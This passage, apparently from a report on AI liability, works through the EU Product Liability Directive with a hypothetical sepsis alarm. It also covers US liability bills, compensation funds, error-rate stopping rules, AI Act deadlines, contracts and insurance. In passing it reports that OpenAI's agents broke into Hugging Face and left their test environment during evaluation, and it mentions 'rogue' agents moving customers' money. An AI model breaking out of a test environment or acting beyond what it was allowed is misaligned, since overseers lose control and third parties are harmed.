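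| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, causation or both |

The company can try to rebut each presumption. The last row matters most for opaque systems. The recitals mention machine learning as a reason proof may be too difficult, and claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works or why its design makes causation hard to prove. But the Directive does not define "likely". The recitals imply only that it is a lower standard than the high probability many national courts require, so judges in different countries may apply it differently.

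A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the company knew. A company that never tested its alarm on maternity patients could not use this defence if such a test would have revealed the problem. Knowledge from the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product counts, so a company that can still update its alarm probably has to follow research published after the sale.

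The defence is harder to assess for a failure that occurs once in 100 million uses. The company could argue that no practical test would have found it, while the claimant could argue that researchers already knew such systems fail in rare cases. The defence applies only if the defect itself was undiscoverable, so general knowledge that AI makes mistakes should not defeat it automatically. Member states may keep existing laws that remove the defence, or pass new ones for particular types of product where the public interest justifies it.

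The Directive compensates people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage. Some earlier examples show where the limits would fall if the same losses occurred under the Directive:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Kidney damage after a missed diagnosis | Yes |
| The death of a bystander hit by a car on Autopilot | Yes |
| A software company's deleted database | No, because the data had a professional use |
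| The money Jake Moffatt lost on his flights | No, because the loss was purely financial |
| Damage to Mark Walters's reputation | No |
| A job applicant's rejection by a discriminatory hiring system | No |

The first two would still require proof of a defect, and other laws may cover the rest. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that handle money. JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses these agents cause, and the Directive does not change this. But companies cannot use a contract to exclude liability for damage the Directive covers.

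### A claim over a faulty update

Suppose the company starts selling its alarm in an EU country in January 2027. In June it releases an update that raises the miss rate from 4% to 7%. In September the updated alarm misses a patient, who suffers permanent kidney damage. A claim against the company might go as follows:

1. The patient establishes that the Directive applies. The alarm is software that reached the market after 8 December 2026, the company is its manufacturer, and the Directive covers personal injury.
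2. The patient asks for evidence. Medical records showing sepsis and no alert, together with the date of the update, should make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose its test results and the outputs of both versions. If the hospital is not a defendant, national rules determine whether it has to hand over its logs.
3. The patient argues that the update made the alarm defective. The company may reply that the old version was just a better product, which is not enough by itself. But people can reasonably expect an update not to make a safety alarm miss 75% more patients. The company would have a stronger case if the update had also removed so many false alarms that nurses responded faster to the rest.
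4. The court presumes causation, because kidney damage is a typical result of missing sepsis. The company can rebut this by running the patient's record through the old version and showing that it would have missed the patient too.
5. The company looks for a defence. It can't argue that the defect arose after January, because the defect came from its own update. It can't argue that the defect was undiscoverable either, since running the update on old patient records would have revealed it.
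6. The court sets the compensation. Even if the hospital had carelessly stopped the nurses' own checks, the company would owe the patient the full amount, though national law may let it recover a share from the hospital.

The presumption of causation also makes it risky for the company to delete the old version. Its only evidence would then be the overall miss rates and the 43% probability of causation. At common law, the patient would lose on that evidence. Under the Directive, the company would have to persuade the court that a 57% probability that the error did not cause the harm is enough to rebut the presumption, and national courts may disagree about whether it is.

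If the company had first sold the alarm in 2025, the old rules would normally apply. To use the new rules, the patient would have to argue that the June update was a substantial modification, because under the recitals a product counts as newly released when its maker substantially modifies it.

### Proposals for new liability laws

The Directive does little for someone complaining about a deployer's conduct or a loss such as discrimination. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped with such claims. It would have still required fault but made proof easier by letting courts order disclosure and presume a link between a party's fault and the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI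 liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The European Parliament split over the subject in a debate on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, already provides a full rulebook, though Stanciuc notes that parts of it are not yet in force.

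If an AI product burned down a house, as a charger might, the Product Liability Directive would already cover the damage. The AI Act regulates how companies develop and use AI but gives injured people no right to compensation. It can help them indirectly, because a court may presume that a product is defective if it breaches the Act's mandatory safety requirements.

Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) describes how recent incidents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm before commercial deployment. A manufacturer is not liable under the Directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. OpenAI's agents were being evaluated when they broke into Hugging Face. Lawyers could dispute whether such a test counts as putting a product into service, and a company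 would bear much of the loss anyway. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

In the United States, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced plans on 29 September 2026 for a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. Hawley led a hearing on the subject the next day. On 1 October, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions,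 lawmakers say* that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced the legislation.

Most of the other Republicans on the panel were more concerned about falling behind China. The White House had just announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding". Andy Kim, the panel's senior Democrat, doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough. In October a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier to sue developers over harm from AI, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

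Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. A law limited to recklessness would not help someone hurt by an error that was nobody's fault. It could also reward a company for not investigating risks, because liability would depend heavily on what the company knew. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that criminal law may be limited by the need to prove intent, a standard lawmakers wrote with people in mind. Roll Call reports that Ohm thought existing tort law could adapt to AI, but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, which would apply regardless of fault or what the developer knew.

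### No-fault compensation funds

Strict liability for defects still leaves some people without compensation. The alarm may have been as safe as anyone could expect, the defect may have been undiscoverable, or the company may be bankrupt. A compensation fund could pay these people whether or not anyone was at fault. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of some blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

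Some countries already have no-fault compensation for other risks. New Zealand has compensated most accidental injuries without proof of fault since 1974, and largely bars people from suing over them. The United States compensates people for certain vaccine injuries with money from a tax on each dose. The Product Liability Directive allows member states to use compensation schemes, preferably without public money, when nobody is liable or the liable companies have failed. Some member states already compensate people for harm from medicines that were not defective.

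An AI fund could collect a small charge for each use. If a country's hospitals monitor two million patients a year with AI, and 40 of them suffer injuries for which nobody is liable, a charge of €20 per patient would cover compensation of €1 million for each injured patient.

The main objection is that a fund pays for harm without preventing it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that no-fault schemes can draw attention away from who was to blame, who owes an explanation, and who should have made the system safer. A flat charge also costs a careful developer as much as a careless one. The fund could charge developers according to how many injuries their systems have caused, but when injuries are rare, the charges would mostly reflect luck. If two equally safe systems with equal use caused six injuries between them, one system would account for at least four about 69% of the time.

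A fund that covers only AI would also treat similar patients differently. It would compensate a patient whose sepsis an alarm missed, but not one whose sepsis a careful nurse missed. And because sepsis can damage kidneys even with prompt treatment, the fund would still have to decide which injuries the alarm's error caused. A scheme for all medical injuries, like New Zealand's, avoids the unequal treatment but costs much more.

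A fund could operate alongside liability. It could pay the patient quickly, investigate the error, and then recover the money from any party found liable. The Directive permits this where national law transfers the patient's claim to the fund. A fund would also have more money and expertise than a single patient to demand a company's records and rerun its model, and it could publish its findings. It could pay on proof of injury and its cause alone, while requiring the company and the hospital to explain to the patient what happened.

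## Settling responsibility before deployment

The company and the hospital in the sepsis case would have had much less to argue about if they had agreed on five documents before anyone switched the alarm on:

| Document | Possible content for the sepsis alarm | Dispute it narrows |
|---|---|---|
| Intended operating conditions | Adult general wards, with new readings at least every four hours. Not tested in maternity or on children | Whether the hospital used the alarm outside its tested conditions |
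| Error rate, with its interval and subgroups | Missed 20 of 200 patients with sepsis (10%, interval 7% to 15%). Over-80s: 6 of 30 (20%, interval 10% to 37%). Maternity: no data | What each party knew |
| Threshold at which use must stop | 10 or more misses among the first 50 sepsis patients of a quarter | Whether it was careless to carry on |
| Named party who watches for it | The deputy medical director, who can switch the alarm off | Who should have noticed |
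| Rule on records | Both parties keep inputs, outputs and settings for ten years, and the company keeps every released version in working order | What happened and what caused it |

Operating conditions are most useful when the software enforces them, because a condition that appears only in a manual may protect the company but not patients. The company could have built the alarm to stay off for anyone admitted through obstetrics until the hospital had run a local trial, much as General Motors' Super Cruise worked only on mapped highways.

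The parties also need to agree explicitly on whether the error rate is an estimate or a promise, though either can be fair. If the company only reports what it measured, the hospital carries the risk that the true miss rate is 15%. If the company promises a rate of no more than 12%, it carries the risk that the true rate is higher, and will probably charge for that.

Records have to last longer than the time limit for suing. In England, someone with a personal injury normally has three years to sue from the injury, or from when they learned of it, so logs deleted after 30 days are little help. Records for agents have to be more detailed because agents act as well as answer. JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026) argues that controls on agents must operate at the point of execution and leave tamper-evident evidence, meaning any later alteration would show.

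### A stopping rule with numbers

Suppose the hospital also uses an AI system to draft discharge letters, and an error is a wrong drug or dose. The hospital and the developer agree on an error rate of 2%. Each month a pharmacist checks a random sample of 400 letters against the patients' records. At 2%, the pharmacist should expect eight errors, but the count will vary by chance. If errors are independent, the chance of exactly *k* errors is

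P(*k*) = C(400, *k*) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(400, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* letters from 400. Adding up the chances of every count at or above a trigger gives the rate of false alarms. Repeating the sum with a higher error rate shows how often the rule would miss a real deterioration.

| Errors that trigger a review | False alarm in a given month | At least one false alarm in a year | Month's check misses a rise to 3% | Month's check misses a rise to 4% |
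|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or more | 11% | 75% | 46% | 12% |
| 15 or more | 1.6% | 18% | 77% | 36% |
| 18 or more | 0.1% | 1.7% | 94% | 66% |

A trigger of 15 is a reasonable compromise. It causes a needless review about once in five years. If the error rate doubles, the chance that no review has been triggered is 36% after one month, 13% after two and 5% after three. If the hospital sends 3,000 letters a month, each month of delay means about 60 extra letters with a wrong drug or dose. If the hospital thinks this is too many, it can lower the trigger and accept more reviews, or check more letters.

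The rule is poor at detecting a rise in the error rate to 3%. Adding a quarterly trigger of 35 or more errors in 1,200 letters helps. That many errors would occur by chance in about 2% of quarters at the agreed rate, and in 59% of quarters at 3%.

If the hospital doesn't want to withdraw the system every time the count reaches 15, it could review the system at that point and stop using it immediately at 20. A count of 20 or more would occur about once in 4,700 months at the agreed error rate, but in 83% of months at an error rate of 6%.

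These figures assume that the pharmacist finds every error in the sample. If the pharmacist notices only 70% of them, a true rate of 4% looks like 2.8%, and the chance of catching it in a given month falls from 64% to 16%. The parties should have a second person recheck some of the letters. They should also agree on the trigger and the sampling method in advance, because a hospital that likes the system may be tempted to explain away a bad month.

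The rule simplifies later arguments about fault. If a wrong dose harms a patient after months of counts around eight, it is hard to argue that the hospital should have noticed a deterioration. If the count was 17 in March and the hospital was still using the system unchanged in June, it has to explain why. But the patient never agreed to the 2% and can still argue that it was too high to begin with.

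Counting works less well for rare events. At the expected miss rate of 10%, the sepsis alarm would reach its trigger of 10 misses in 50 patients by chance in about 2.5% of quarters. If the miss rate doubled to 20%, it would reach the trigger in only 56% of quarters. Maternity has five sepsis cases a year, too few for any count to give a useful warning, so blocking the alarm there until after a trial is the better safeguard.

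### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will make parts of this compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants and many AI medical devices. The Act calls the developer a "provider".

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Build the system to record events automatically, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
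| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do this |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written plan | Follow the instructions for use, watch how the system operates, and suspend it if it may present a risk |
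| Serious incidents | Report to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for the most widespread | Tell the provider immediately, then the authorities |

Providers must also state the system's intended purpose and its accuracy, including, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The Act doesn't set a threshold for when to stop using a system, so the parties have to choose their own. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is much shorter than the time an injured person may have to sue. For medical devices, most injuries are reported through the separate system in medical device law.

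Almost none of these duties bind anyone yet. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and in July 2026 legislators fixed new dates in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now |
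|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

These dates cover logging, human oversight and the deployer's duties. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter on providers' monitoring and incident reports, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until the later dates, so that chapter seems to bind no one before then. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that providers will still need a monitoring system and plan, although the Commission will now publish guidance with a template, due by 2 September 2027, instead of a binding template.

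A developer that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption spares developers the cost of redoing paperwork for products already in use, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and delay major improvements.

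The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Since February 2025, providers and deployers had been responsible for ensuring that staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Another change lets the Commission limit some of the provider's duties, including those on logging and oversight, where product law already gives equal protection. It does not let the Commission limit the hospital's duties as a deployer.

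The EU's AI Office has a new power that could help investigators. It supervises AI systems built by the same company or corporate group as their underlying general-purpose model, and it can order the companies it supervises to give access to these systems, explain them and keep relevant data. An injured person cannot use this power directly.

### Responsibility inside a model developer

Naming "the company" as the responsible party can leave nobody in charge within it. For developers of general-purpose models, Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2025 as the date when the AI Act's duties began. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires those whose models could cause very large-scale harm to allocate four responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in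 the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets that requirement:

- Risk ownership is managing the risks themselves, usually as an executive with power over the model's release.
- Support and monitoring means helping the risk owners and checking on them, for example as a chief risk officer.
- Risk oversight is supervision of the whole process, typically by a committee of the board.
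- Assurance is an independent check on whether the process works, for instance by internal auditors.

Developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they allocate responsibility, and must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Commission's report focuses on this allocation as the part most in need of clarification, and includes a checklist based partly on practice in other safety-critical industries.

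Separating the roles matters because an executive who wants to release a model is badly placed to judge whether its tests were good enough. If agents leave a test environment, as OpenAI's did, investigators can ask who owned that risk and what the monitoring team told that person. The allocation does not determine who compensates an injured person, and it covers large-scale risks rather than individual errors such as a wrong dose in one letter. But a hospital could copy the structure on a smaller scale by having someone other than the manager who bought an alarm count the cases it misses.

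### How contracts move losses

Contracts can settle who pays before anyone knows whether there will be a loss. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) reports that the taskforce expects contracts to remain the main way of allocating AI losses among the businesses involved. It gives the example of a retailer that loses millions in sales because its AI system underestimates demand before Christmas.

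Suppose the retailer loses £4 million. The supplier had promised a certain accuracy but capped its liability at the annual fee of £200,000, and the developer of the underlying model had excluded liability for how customers use it. Even if the retailer proves that the supplier broke its promise, it recovers £200,000 and bears the other £3.8 million, and a court can reach that result without deciding who was most at fault.

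An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's loss, can divide losses more precisely. The alarm company could promise to repay the hospital for claims over missed patients on general wards, and the hospital could promise to repay the company for claims over any other use. The hospital would then pay for the maternity patient's injury, even if the patient sued the company. But an indemnity covers losses only up to the amount that the party giving it can pay.

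Such terms tend to favour whoever writes them. *Europe struggles to address AI liability*, from the think tank CEPA, argues that small businesses and citizens who adopt AI bear most of the risk, and that the companies creating it should bear the cost. This criticism is fair when customers cannot negotiate the developer's standard terms. It applies less to a hospital group that can negotiate and that intends to use a system in ways the developer advised against.

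The law limits these terms. A contract cannot normally take rights from someone who never agreed to it, so a clause between the company and the hospital does not stop a patient from suing either of them. In England, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, although two businesses can agree which of them ultimately pays. Terms that exclude liability for other losses caused by negligence must be reasonable, and terms with consumers must be fair. The EU's Product Liability Directive also overrides terms that exclude liability for the damage it covers.

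### JPMorgan and customers' AI agents

JPMorgan executives said on an earnings call on 13 October 2026 that customers could be liable for losses if an AI agent using their bank login did something they didn't want, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). They said this to investors, and it isn't a published contract term, so its legal effect depends on the account agreement and the law.

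Under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a consumer who promptly reports an unauthorised transfer usually loses no more than $50, and the bank cannot remove that protection by contract. But a transfer generally does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the login to the person who made it. Under the official commentary, this is true even when that person exceeds the customer's instructions, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The rule was written with relatives and colleagues in mind, and an AI agent is not a person, so a court would have to decide whether to treat its transfers as those of the company running it. 中财网 (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reports that no federal law fully settles how developers, deployers and users should share such losses.

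JPMorgan's position has some logic, since the customer chose the agent and the bank may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. But the customer probably knows less about the agent's error rate than anyone else, and the developer, who could do the most to reduce errors, is not a party to the account agreement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that AI laboratories should not get immunity and that holding developers responsible for their products was the best route to safety.

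Limiting what an agent can do avoids much of the dispute. Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that JPMorgan blocks outside agents that try to log in with customers' credentials, but supports data sharing that customers authorise through approved services. Scalable Capital, a German bank, lets AI assistants prepare trades, but customers must approve the trades and the assistants cannot withdraw money. Meta is developing a protocol for agents to identify themselves and get the customer's permission, which could also give a court a record of what the customer had allowed.

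### Insurance for AI performance

A developer or deployer can also pay an insurer to take the risk. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover for AI performance since 2018. The insurer examines the system's test results, agrees on a level of performance and pays if the system falls below it. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a similar policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London. The Financial Times reported that the policy would not pay for one wrong answer but might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

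The hospital could insure its discharge letters in this way, because it has a definition of an error, an agreed error rate and a monthly count. The premium would also give the hospital information about the likely error rate, because an insurer that loses money when the rate is worse than stated has more reason than the developer to examine the developer's figures.

Other insurers have been withdrawing from AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several types of liability policy, covering any use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked regulators to allow exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them.

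A business may therefore find that its ordinary policy no longer covers AI errors, while its performance policy covers only a measured fall in accuracy. It could then have no cover for a single disastrous letter from a system that still met its 2% target.

Insurers have reason to worry when many customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 100 hospitals, each with a 2% chance of a £1 million claim in a year. It will pay £2 million a year on average. If the hospitals' systems fail independently, the chance of eight or more claims in a year is about one in a thousand. If all the hospitals use the same model, there could instead be a 2% chance that a faulty update affects them all and the insurer has to pay £100 million. The average cost is the same in both cases, but a small insurer could survive only the independent failures. Clyde & Co also warns that a defect in a shared model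 may stay hidden until it has caused losses across many customers.

Performance cover suits errors that are frequent and easy to check. Rare failures, failures shared by many customers and unpredictable court awards are much harder to price, so the exclusions do not show that insurers think AI is especially error-prone. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, expects insurers to set more accurate premiums as they gather data. The data should help with ordinary errors, but less with new models whose failures may not resemble those of older ones.

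Lior also warns of moral hazard, where insured people take less care, and adverse selection, where those with the highest risks are the most eager to buy. An insurer can reduce both by examining the system before selling the policy and making the monthly checks a condition of cover.

### How these arrangements fail

A developer can write operating conditions so broad that they exclude nothing. "For use by healthcare professionals to support clinical decisions" covers maternity, children and intensive care, whether or not anyone tested the alarm there. A buyer can check for this by asking the developer to name a plausible use that the conditions rule out, and to show test results for the main uses they allow. Conditions can also be too narrow. If the developer requires perfect records and a nurse at every bedside, no real hospital will meet the conditions, and the developer can blame the hospital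 for any error.

Human oversight often fails because the people responsible have too little time or information. A doctor who has to approve 400 letters in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, which is not enough to compare it with the patient's record. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He also argued that requiring human oversight can make flawed systems look acceptable and shift responsibility away from the agencies and companies behind them.

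The hospital can test its oversight by planting errors in draft letters and removing any that doctors miss before the letters go out. If doctors catch 15 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 44%. The hospital would then know that its review misses most errors, and could no longer blame a doctor for missing one without explaining why it kept the review unchanged.

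Warnings can also be used mainly to shift blame, as general notices that AI makes mistakes often are. The AI Act leaves some room for this. A developer must normally cooperate with a company that turns its system into a high-risk one, but Steptoe notes an exception if the developer expressly ruled out that change. The exception is reasonable if the developer means what it says, but a developer whose sales staff are offering the same system to hospitals should not be able to rely on the warning.
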